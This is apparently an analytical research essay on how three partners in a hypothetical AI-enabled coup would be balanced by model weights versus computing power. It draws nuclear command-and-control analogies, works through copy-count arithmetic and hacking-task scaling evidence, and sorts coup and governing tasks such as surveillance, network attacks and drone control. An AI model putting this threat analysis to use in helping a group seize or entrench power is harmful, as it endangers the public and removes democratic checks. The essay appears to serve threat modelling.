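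How much that would hurt depends on the group's lead over the models that anyone can already download, and losing a lead of a few months would not end a regime. The threat also works only once, and a false alarm could trigger it, which is a problem Waltz wanted to avoid. Sagan describes how Saddam Hussein authorized officers in advance to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed Baghdad had come under nuclear attack, and a severed communications link could count as evidence. Similarly, a friend holding a drive with the weights might lose phone contact with a partner and conclude that the partner had been murdered.

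### Coded locks on warheads

Nuclear states have long had to decide what a person guarding a weapon should be able to do with it. In 1960 a committee of the US Congress learned that some American warheads in Europe had little more protection than an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, credit this discovery with the introduction of permissive action links, which are coded locks built into the weapon. The locks keep the arming circuit open until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. An American president could therefore leave a warhead at an ally's air base without letting the ally use it.

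Encrypted weights on a protected chip serve a similar purpose to a warhead's code, since a company can put its model in someone else's building and keep the key. An important difference is that someone who gets readable weights out of the chip can copy them forever, and changing the key later will not stop this, whereas someone who gets a warhead's code can cause only one explosion.

Locks can also stop a weapon from firing when it is needed. Peter Feaver, a political scientist whom Sokolski and Tertrais cite, describes a conflict between "always" and "never". A weapon should always fire when the right person orders it and never fire otherwise. A state spreads its weapons out and lets more people use them to ensure the first, but gathers them in one place and keeps the codes with its top leaders to ensure the second. Armed forces have usually favoured "always". The US Strategic Air Command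 reportedly used launch procedures that bypassed the normal codes until 1977, and British crews armed one type of bomb, in service until 1998, by turning a bicycle-lock key.

The three partners also can't have both joint control of the model and a separate deterrent for each of them. A copy deters only if its owner can use it alone, even when the other two are against them. If two partners must agree to unlock the model, it is safer from theft and from impulsive use by any one partner, but they lose the equal deterrents that the copies were meant to provide.

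### Four weapons out of their owners' hands

In four political crises, one group had a nuclear weapon, another could use it, and a third could interfere.

**Ukraine, 1991–1994.** When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range warheads were on Ukrainian soil, which nominally made Ukraine the world's third-largest nuclear power. Moscow kept the launch codes and the command system. Sokolski and Tertrais report that in late 1991 Ukraine tried to make sure that Russia couldn't launch the warheads either, and that it later ordered a study of how to get around the codes. When Ukrainian officers received a misdirected order to swear loyalty to Russia, the government blocked the withdrawal of smaller battlefield weapons and took steps to gain access to the launch systems. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the long-range warheads.

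Ukraine had the weapons on its territory while Moscow controlled them, though each could make them difficult for the other to use. The data-center owner would be in Ukraine's position if the company head had supplied encrypted weights and kept the key. Whoever holds the hardware gains an advantage over time. Ukraine had missile engineers and factories, and with a few years' work it might have replaced Moscow's controls with its own. An owner with skilled staff and physical access to the chips could similarly try to get around the encryption. In the meantime, Ukraine's bargaining power came largely from Russia and the United States wanting the warheads back. The data-center owner would lack that source of bargaining power if the company head had kept a copy of the weights.

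In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. At Reggane, far to the south in the Sahara, a French team had a nuclear device almost ready to test, and the rebels wanted it. General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test site, refused to hand it over, and the team set it off on 25 April. Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire* reports French researcher Bruno Tertrais's argument that the crisis hurried the test, despite poor weather and worries about the preparations. The team had planned a test for about then anyway, and Tertrais thinks the danger was smaller than later accounts suggest.

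Exploding the device ended the dispute over who would possess it. The partners couldn't settle a dispute over weights this way, since deleting one copy leaves the others. But they could destroy things that exist only once. A data-center manager who hears that soldiers are on the way could erase the keys sealed in the hardware or wreck the cooling system. The manager would first have to choose a side, as Thiry did, and none of the partners could be sure in advance which side that would be.

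In August 1991, the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had a briefcase called the Cheget, which he could use to authorize a nuclear strike. The defense minister and the chief of the general staff each had one too. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) draws on testimony that prosecutors collected after the failed coup against Gorbachev that month. The KGB, which ran the president's communications, cut him off at his holiday house in Crimea on 18 August. At 4:32 p.m., the officers who looked after his briefcase there lost every line except a radio telephone, which soon failed too. When they asked why, they were told it was a breakdown, and their commander in Moscow was later told that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The next day the general staff ordered the officers back to Moscow, and they flew there with the briefcase, its memory erased.

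The plotters had taken away the president's control with little more than a telephone exchange, but they didn't gain it themselves. According to Tsypkin, operators in Moscow deactivated the other two briefcases, and the heads of the three services with long-range nuclear weapons agreed to keep the plotters from giving those forces orders. There is no evidence that Gennady Yanaev, whom the plotters had put in Gorbachev's place, ever received a briefcase. Accounts differ on who could still have launched a strike. The officer in charge of the president's link testified that the whole system stopped working without his terminal, while the head of the Soviet defense industry said that the general staff could retaliate without him. Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about this in Moscow on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

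The AI counterpart of a nuclear briefcase is an administrator's account. A partner who takes the company head's laptop and password does not securely control the model, because the engineers on duty can close the account in a minute. They might also keep the system running for whomever they prefer. As in Moscow, cutting someone off takes one cooperative person with the right access, whereas taking over requires many people to go along with it.

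American forces use Incirlik air base in southern Turkey, and outside analysts estimated that its vaults held about 50 American nuclear bombs in July 2016. On 15 July, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government, and tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the plotters' jets. The authorities then cut the base's outside electricity, and police arrested its Turkish commander. The Americans ran the base on generators for about a week.

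Nobody tried to take the bombs, and the United States kept both possession and control of them. The Turkish government did show that it could cut off the base's electricity and decide who entered and left. This hardly mattered for the bombs, which remain usable in a vault without electricity. A data center that loses its outside supply, however, can run only until its generators run out of fuel, and then every copy running there stops. The comparison between weights and warheads is most misleading on this point, because losing outside electricity only inconvenienced the guards at Incirlik but would disarm a partner whose power depends on AI.

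### Warheads and designs for warheads

Weights resemble warheads for a partner who has a readable copy, has chips and electricity that the other two can't reach, and could use a few running copies of the model to do something they could neither bear nor prevent. If the other two also have some reason to believe this, the partner can deter them largely regardless of how many racks they own. Such a partner is possible, but getting a copy of the weights is easier than meeting the other conditions.

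Model weights without the computing power to run them resemble a warhead design. Sokolski and Tertrais recount that a smuggling network led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied three Pakistani warhead designs in the 1990s. It passed one to Libya and had the other two in digital form, as easy to copy as weights. Libya never built a bomb. It had not enriched any uranium for one, and it was short of the factories and specialists it needed. Even a country with specialists can end up with a poor design. Sagan quotes an inspector who saw Iraq's design after the 1991 Gulf War and thought the bomb would be dangerous to be near if it fell off a desk.

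AI chips are easier to get than enriched uranium, however. Companies sell them openly, and hospitals, banks and universities own some, so a security chief with a copy of the weights could collect two servers in a night. That partner might be able to use the model for a single act of sabotage within days, whereas Libya spent many years failing to turn a weapon design into a bomb. But two servers are nowhere near enough to replace the army and the civil service, so a partner with that aim would still lack the computing power to make use of the copied weights.

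## How computing power sets the number of running copies

To find how many copies of a model a partner can run, divide the partner's usable computing power by what one copy needs. Each weight that takes part in producing a token (a word or part of one) costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, so the operations per token come to about twice the number of active parameters. The number of running copies is then

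*N* = (*C* × *F* × *u*) ÷ (*k* × *s*),

where *C* is the number of chips, *F* the operations each chip can do in a second, *u* the share of that capacity the software manages to use, *k* the operations per token, and *s* the tokens each copy gets through in a second.

Suppose the model has 50 billion active parameters, a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the software uses 20 percent of that, and each copy generates 50 tokens a second, faster than anyone can read.

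1. One token takes 2 × 50 billion, or 10¹¹, operations.
2. One copy therefore needs 50 × 10¹¹, or 5 × 10¹², operations a second.
3. One chip supplies 20 percent of 10¹⁵, or 2 × 10¹⁴, operations a second.
4. Dividing the third figure by the second gives 40 copies per chip.

If the data-center owner has 220,000 chips, the number in one data center that an AI company has leased, the owner can run 8.8 million copies. A security chief with 1,000 chips can run 40,000. Both have the same weights, so the 220-to-1 difference comes entirely from the chips. The two servers from the earlier sections, with 16 chips in total, would run 640 copies.

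### A check against real servers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a day's traffic from early 2025, which allows a rough check of the formula. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), DeepSeek's models wrote 168 billion tokens in 24 hours on an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 1,070 tokens a second per chip. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the average speed as 20 to 22 tokens a second per stream, so each chip was writing about 50 streams of text at once. At 50 tokens a second per stream, the same output would support only about 21 streams, roughly half of what the formula gives.

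Most of the missing capacity went to reading input. Users sent 608 billion tokens that day. DeepSeek had stored earlier work on 342 billion of them, which left 266 billion to process. About 37 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token, so reading and writing together took about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, almost exactly what the worked example allows. The match is partly luck, because this count leaves out the work of relating each token to the text before it. But it suggests that the formula is about right for all the tokens a chip processes and too high for output alone.

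*Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a harsher test, in which each chip handled 982 tokens a second while each user received 50 a second. Each request involved reading about 8,000 tokens and writing about 1,000, and the total seems to include both. If so, each chip wrote only about 110 tokens a second, enough for two copies. The test used single requests, not long conversations, so there was probably little earlier work to reuse.

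At 2 to 20 copies per chip, the data-center owner could run 440,000 to 4.4 million copies, and the security chief 2,000 to 20,000. The ratio is still 220 to 1 if both have the same kind of chip and use it equally well.

### Why memory matters as much as arithmetic

A chip keeps the model's weights in its memory and has to fetch them again for every token it generates. The rate at which memory delivers data is called memory bandwidth. Galicer, Nikulin and Branch report in *Unweight*, an engineering post from the internet company Cloudflare, that Nvidia's H100 chip can process data nearly 600 times faster than its memory can deliver it.

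A chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can read 50 gigabytes of active weights 80 times a second. Each token requires one read, so a single copy running alone writes at most 80 tokens a second and uses less than 1 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Serving many copies together uses more of that capacity, because each time the chip reads the weights, it computes the next token for every copy. With 40 copies each writing 50 tokens a second, it uses the 20 percent assumed in the worked example. A partner who needs only one copy still has to occupy the whole machine, and can run several dozen more on it at little extra cost.

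The number of copies that can share a chip also depends on the chip's memory. Besides the weights, the chip has to store a record of everything each copy has read and written. The 16-chip installation of Kimi K3 had about 103 gigabytes of weights on each chip, which leaves roughly 600 gigabytes across all 16 for these records. If each copy's record takes 5 gigabytes, which is plausible for long jobs, about 120 copies fit, rather than the 640 that the arithmetic gives.

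The H100 and the H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens a second per H100, compared with 982 per H200. At one byte each, DeepSeek R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a standard server with eight H100s. SemiAnalysis tried fewer set-ups on the H100, so part of the thirteenfold gap may come from the software.

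Using more chips together can close this gap. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100* (2025) describes a model spread over 12 servers, which left most of each chip's memory free because each held only a small part of the weights. Each server generated 22,300 tokens a second, or nearly 2,800 per chip, though probably more slowly for each user than in SemiAnalysis's test. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, similarly warns, based on theoretical calculations, that one server may have too little memory space and bandwidth to serve enough users to pay for itself. This penalty affects somebody with one or two servers. A security chief with 1,000 chips has more than enough to avoid it, and the data-center owner gains little further efficiency from having 220,000.

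Counting chips can also mislead when the types differ. The H20, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules, has only 15 percent of the H800's arithmetic speed but more memory. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports about 710 output tokens a second from each H20 in a test, two-thirds of what DeepSeek got from an H800 in daily service. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 1,779 tokens a second for the B300, a newer chip, and 982 for the H200 under the same conditions. A partner with a thousand B300s may therefore be able to run nearly as many copies as one with two thousand H200s.

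The partners can make each copy run faster, but only by running far fewer copies. On the H200, SemiAnalysis measured 1,388 tokens a second per chip when each user received 30, but only 249 when each received 100. Making each copy a little over three times as fast thus cuts the number of copies by a factor of about 19, rather than the factor of about three that the formula would suggest. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* describes a similar choice between more than 250 tokens a second for one user and more than 30,000 a second in total from the same eight chips. During a crisis, when the partners want answers immediately, each would have far fewer copies than on an ordinary day.

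### Other ways to spend the same chips

A partner with more compute than its tasks require can use the surplus to improve each answer. One copy can reason for longer, check its work and try again, or several copies can attempt the same problem separately. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. In practice, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and someone has to recognize the right answer.

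The chips can also train a better model. DeepSeek moves machines from serving users to research and training at night, when fewer people use it. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model. If the 50-billion-parameter model needs 10 trillion tokens of further training, and the chips run at the same utilization as in the worked example, the security chief's 1,000 chips would take about 174 days. The owner's 220,000 would take 19 hours if the work divided perfectly, which it wouldn't. A partner who has more chips, and people who know how to train models, can therefore improve their copy beyond the others'.

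### How much longer thinking helps

The best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported giving models unusually large token budgets for their private collections of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older models did.

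A partner with 220 times as much compute is just under eight doublings ahead. In an example from AISI, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. If that rate continued, the larger partner would be about 40 points ahead on a single hard task. That is a big advantage, but far smaller than 220 to 1. The larger partner gets the full 220-to-1 advantage only when there are enough separate jobs to occupy all its copies.

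AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the lowest rental price SemiAnalysis quotes, 1,000 H200 chips cost about $1,220 an hour, so the security chief could pay for roughly 120 attempts an hour at the average cost for the same money. AISI and Irregular found that as the budget for each attempt grows, the cost per success first falls and then rises. They attribute the rise to attempts that continue after the model has made a fatal mistake or gone down a dead end.

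Better weights can improve results more than extra tokens do. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. But with the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. A partner with an old copy of the weights would struggle to make up that difference with more chips.

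Long tasks need the most tokens. AISI measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon on narrow hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI notes elsewhere that the longest of these tasks takes a person 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already succeeded almost every time on the same tasks with 2.5 million tokens, so extra compute could improve their results only slightly.

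AISI estimates that a model uses millions of tokens to do an hour of a person's work and billions to do a week's. The research institute Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR built MirrorCode, a test in which models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on the test and made progress that earlier models could not.

Outside hacking, the results are more mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five other kinds of test in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, with ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right. They then compared scores at the largest budget testers normally allow with scores at their own larger budget.

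| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
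| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming tests start from large budgets, so their small gains show little about how much the first few million tokens help. On HealthBench, however, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and using hundreds of times as many made almost no difference. The mathematics result is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and varied a lot from model to model. On AISI's short hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues looked at were still improving at 50 million tokens.

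Splitting a fixed token budget among ten separate attempts helped most on knowledge questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance that at least one attempt was right was 61 percent, against 42 percent for a single long attempt. In mathematics the gain was smaller, from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and three of the newer models did worse with split attempts. McFadyen and colleagues also found that answering repeatedly raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 when it wasn't. A partner breaking into a computer finds out immediately whether an attempt has worked, while someone planning how to win over the army finds out much later and may get only one attempt.

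MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, is more sceptical. Its *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that returns diminish and that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens. That fits HealthBench and older models, many of which AISI says used to stall early. It fits the hacking results up to 100 million tokens only in the sense that each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the last.

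### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI combined long thinking with a very large number of copies to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents, meaning copies that could use tools and message one another. They reached a proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also puts the number of agents at 10,000. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

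Spread evenly, that is about 41 tokens a second per agent, close to the 50 in the worked example. At 40 copies per chip, 10,000 agents would fit on 250 chips, and at 2 copies per chip they would need 5,000. OpenAI has not published the size of the model, which may well do more arithmetic per token than the one in the example. Still, a partner with 1,000 chips, or somewhat more, might have been able to carry out a run that solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The estimated price is further evidence of this. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes part about $6.5 million.

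The data-center owner could run dozens or hundreds of groups this size at once, but could not count on finishing in minutes, because each agent wrote about 13 million tokens one after another and later work built on earlier findings. Extra chips let more groups explore more ideas, but they don't shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

It's unclear how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI did not report repeating the attempt with fewer, and nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff gave that result to the Navier–Stokes agents and passed useful ideas between groups. The model was also significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so a rival with the same chips and older weights might have failed. Mathematics also suits this way of working unusually well because a computer can check a proof,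 while there is no comparable check on a plan for keeping control of a capital city. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check, after which nobody had to trust the agents' judgment.

### Millions or billions of workers by 2030

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use a similar division to estimate that there could be 1 to 10 billion human-level copies by 2030. They start from Epoch AI's forecast that the largest company will have computing power equal to 100 million H100 chips. If each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of capacity, the total is 8 × 10²² operations a second, which they round to 10²³. They assume that one copy needs as much computation as a human brain, for which estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

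Dividing the available computing power by the estimates for one brain gives 1 million to 10 billion copies. A middling brain estimate of 10¹⁵ gives 100 million. The estimate of 1 to 10 billion is the top end of the range. Forethought's researchers prefer it because they think recent progress in AI fits the lower brain estimates better, and because they expect AI to become more efficient than a brain once it speeds up its own development.

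Each copy in the worked example needs 5 × 10¹² operations a second, half the lowest estimate for the human brain. We can't tell from the number of chips whether a copy running at that rate can do a person's work, so any answer is an assumption about what AI will be able to do.

Other assumptions in the estimate look generous too. It assumes that chips run at 40 percent of their faster, 8-bit rating, but DeepSeek's traffic used only about 10 percent, which would cut the number of copies to a quarter. It also assumes that every chip runs copies, with none left for training, and it leaves out memory limits. However, better software and smaller models keep reducing the hardware a given job needs. The researchers point out that a company might prefer fewer copies of a more powerful system, or fewer copies of the same system thinking faster. A system thinking ten times as fast as a person could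 do 30 working days' thinking in 24 hours.

This uncertainty does not change the ratio of copies between partners who run the same model on the same kind of chip. If each copy needs a hundred times more computation than expected, both partners have a hundredth as many copies. The uncertainty does affect whether the smaller share is enough to be useful. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, pointed out that once somebody has trained a model, anyone with the weights may be able to run many copies. The commenter thought that the absolute cost of running the model mattered more than its cost relative to training. In the worked example, the partner with less computing power still has 40,000 copies, which is more than the number of staff in many ministries.

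Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing AI that is good at strategy and persuasion as widely as possible, so that no single person gains an overwhelming advantage from it. They consider rules against misuse especially important when inference compute is concentrated, a danger that sharing the model does not remove. They also want to prevent any small group inside an AI company from having much stronger research AI than everyone else, whether through a better model or more compute. The three partners would need a similar rule about chips to be equals, and only the data-center owner could carry it out.

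## Which tasks of taking and keeping power need many running copies

The data-center owner's 220-to-1 lead over the security chief matters only for work that extra copies can improve. A ruler who wants to read every letter in the country needs a great many copies, but having 4 million available doesn't help translate a single letter.

*R*(*N*) is the result a partner gets from *N* running copies. In a threshold task, some number *T* is enough, and *R*(*N*) stays about the same above it. In a scale task, *R*(*N*) keeps rising as the partner adds copies or lets them work for longer. Nearly every task has a limit, so whether it is a threshold task or a scale task depends on how many copies the partners have. On the cautious estimate from real servers, the chief can run 2,000 to 20,000 copies and the owner 440,000 to 4.4 million. A task that needs 500 copies is a threshold task for these two.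 One that needs 200,000 is a scale task, because the chief has too few copies and would do better with every additional chip, even though the owner has more than enough.

Suppose a share *t* of all the tasks are threshold tasks, every task counts equally, and results in the scale tasks are proportional to the number of copies. The chief then achieves

*t* + (1 − *t*) ÷ 220

of what the owner achieves. If *t* is 0.8, that is about 80 percent, and if *t* is 0.2, it is about 20 percent. The chief gets almost nothing from the scale tasks, so the disagreement between the equal-copies view and the compute view comes down almost entirely to *t*.

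This sum probably overstates what the chief can do. A regime that can't defend its computers may lose everything else it has achieved, so failing at one task can do more damage than the sum counts. The minimum number of copies each task needs also adds up. If four jobs need 800 copies each, a chief with 2,000 can do any of them but only two at once. On the other hand, a shortage of copies matters less in some scale tasks, because results rise much more slowly than the number of copies. In the hacking tests, for example, each doubling of effort added about the same number of percentage points.

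### Sorting the tasks

Nobody has measured *R*(*N*) for a coup, so these placements rest on reasoning about what each task involves.

| Task | Opponents without comparable AI | Opponents with comparable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic advice | Threshold | Mostly threshold |
| Finding a software flaw | Threshold | Scale |
| Defending networks | Threshold | Scale |
| Mass surveillance | Scale, up to a limit | Scale, with a higher limit |
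| Running an administration | Scale, up to the caseload | Scale, up to the caseload |
| Directing robots and drones | Threshold for a few units, scale for an army | Scale |
| Military research | Scale | Scale |
| AI research | Scale | Scale |

Strategic advice is the clearest threshold task. Forethought's researchers expect AI to help plotters with political strategy, propaganda and finding weak points in constitutional safeguards. But a leader can follow only one plan and has time to read only a few. A handful of copies that criticize one another's drafts would probably provide most of the benefit. Hundreds more would add little, since nobody can easily check which of a thousand plans is best. If two partners have the same model, the one with more compute can spend longer working out the other's likely replies. That could matter in a fast contest with quick feedback, but it matters less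 among three people whose plans depend mainly on what they know about each other.

An attacker looking for a software flaw needs only one way in. If a system has 20 flaws and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each, the attacker has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If a defender has independently found and fixed 90 percent of the flaws, the attacker's chance of finding one that still works drops to 18 percent, or to 2 percent if the defender has fixed 99 percent. An attacker facing a defender with AI therefore has to search more thoroughly than the defender did.

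Copies of the same model tend to notice the same software flaws, so an owner who has searched for longer has probably already found whatever the smaller partner's copies find. But the owner has to search every system the regime uses, and search again whenever the software changes. A modest number of copies might keep up with human attackers, who work slowly, but a defender who faces thousands of copies needs thousands too.

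The work of mass surveillance grows with the number of people watched. If 50 million people each send and receive 5,000 tokens of text a day, a state must process 250 billion tokens daily to read all of it. At the rate DeepSeek's servers achieved in early 2025, that would take slightly more than 1,000 chips. The chief might have almost enough chips to read a whole country's text, if they were used for nothing else and a model the size of DeepSeek's were good enough. Phone calls, video and following up on suspicions would take many more. A state that already reads everything gains little from reading it again, so the number of copies it needs is limited, though people who use AI to produce misleading messages would raise that number by adding to the text it has to read.

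The number of cases similarly limits how many copies administration can use. Suppose the regime wants to replace a million officials and each copy works five times a person's hours, as Forethought assumes. The regime then needs 200,000 copies, ten to a hundred times as many as the chief has. The owner has at least twice the number needed, but the extra copies would have no cases to handle. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents running on cheap models could soon exist worldwide. Epoch AI has also asked whether there will be enough work for them.

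More copies don't help, though, if the model isn't good enough for the job. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, researchers there tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organization's own work in November 2026, and none met the standard they expect of an employee. Partners who hold the same weights share this limit equally, even if the owner can run more copies.

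The number of copies needed to direct robots and drones depends on the job. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, which assumes that some number is enough. Holding every city takes far more machines, and proportionally more copies to direct them. But the chief might run out of robots before running out of copies. If each robot needs one copy, even 2,000 copies could direct a force the size of several battalions. Against another robot force, numbers and reaction speed matter, and more compute improves both.

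Research could use many copies, with no obvious limit. Forethought's researchers think AI could put orders of magnitude more labor into weapons development, hacking and strategic planning than the whole world does today. But weapons still need factories and tests, so past some point additional copies would wait for results. AI research needs chips both to run the copies that design experiments and to run the experiments. In both weapons and AI research, an opponent's progress reduces the value of one's own.

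### Taking power and keeping it

Most of the threshold tasks come early. A sudden coup may need a plan, a way into a few systems, and control of a few units for a day or two. Running 10,000 copies for one day gives a partner 10,000 copy-days of work, which may be enough. Replacing the million officials takes 200,000 copies every day, or 73 million copy-days a year. The regime must also watch the population, guard its networks and direct its forces at the same time, so a partner who could manage any one of these jobs might still be unable to govern.

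For the same reason, the equal-copies view is more convincing about a betrayal than about the regime that follows. Two servers may be enough to remove two colleagues, but the betrayer would then have to govern with whatever compute remained, and might depend on the owner's staff or on human officials.

The distinction is less sharp when the seizure is slow. A leader who takes several years to seize power has to keep the administration running and the opposition weak throughout, which is already most of the work of keeping power. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the plotters first use AI to develop new autonomous weapons. The coup itself might last only a day, but the research before it would favor whoever had the most compute.

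### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The best argument against the compute view is that the sorting depends on how much hardware each task needs, and that amount keeps falling. Smaller models and better methods let the same chips do more work, so in a few years the chief may be able to do a job that only the owner can do today.

In *The plunging price of thought*, Epoch AI's David Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about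 0.04 cents a question.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. It also finds that benchmark scores improve more slowly when spending on running the models is capped, especially on GPQA Diamond. Some frontier progress has therefore come from using more compute, which a partner with few chips can't do.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds that list prices, adjusted for quality, fell only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last six months of that period. Roodman tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu uses the posted prices of the whole range of models on sale. A partner who can choose any model would see prices fall faster than Zhu's figure suggests.

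None of these figures is quite what the chief needs, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits, and neither helps someone who has 1,000 chips and can't buy more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on a study that separates these causes for models with downloadable weights. Cheaper hardware lowered prices about 1.3-fold a year, and better models and software lowered them about 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8.

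If the work each chip can do grows 3.2-fold a year, the chief's 1,000 chips would do the work of 10,000 of today's in two years and of 100,000 in four. The chief could replace the million officials in two to four years without acquiring more chips. This assumes that the computing power needed for office work falls as fast as it does for science questions, and that a model able to do the work already exists.

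Better methods can also save some of the chips that AI research uses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. On eight research tasks, each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute (plausible range 1.2 to 4.4) as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

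If that rate holds, a partner whose model is six months newer would use experimental compute about four times as efficiently. The company head could get this advantage by keeping new versions from the others, but the gain would be in time. A model twice as efficient finishes in half the time on the same hardware, but that doesn't mean it could finish on time with half the hardware, because a larger cluster allows more experiments in each round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results.

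There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to a race between partners. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. Efficiency roughly halved when they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, though that is too few tasks to be sure of the size of the drop. When they made the older Opus 5.0 think longer while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient and cost 53 percent more, but the result is also compatible with no gain. If the gain is real, the owner could use spare running copies to get more out of each experiment.

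### How far behind the free models are

The chief can benefit from falling costs without the group's own model, by using one with downloadable weights. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best such models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its overall capability index. An earlier measurement found a gap of three months. In hacking, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months.

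Public benchmarks may understate the gap, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The chief could run a small model at home, but small models are further behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the frontier.

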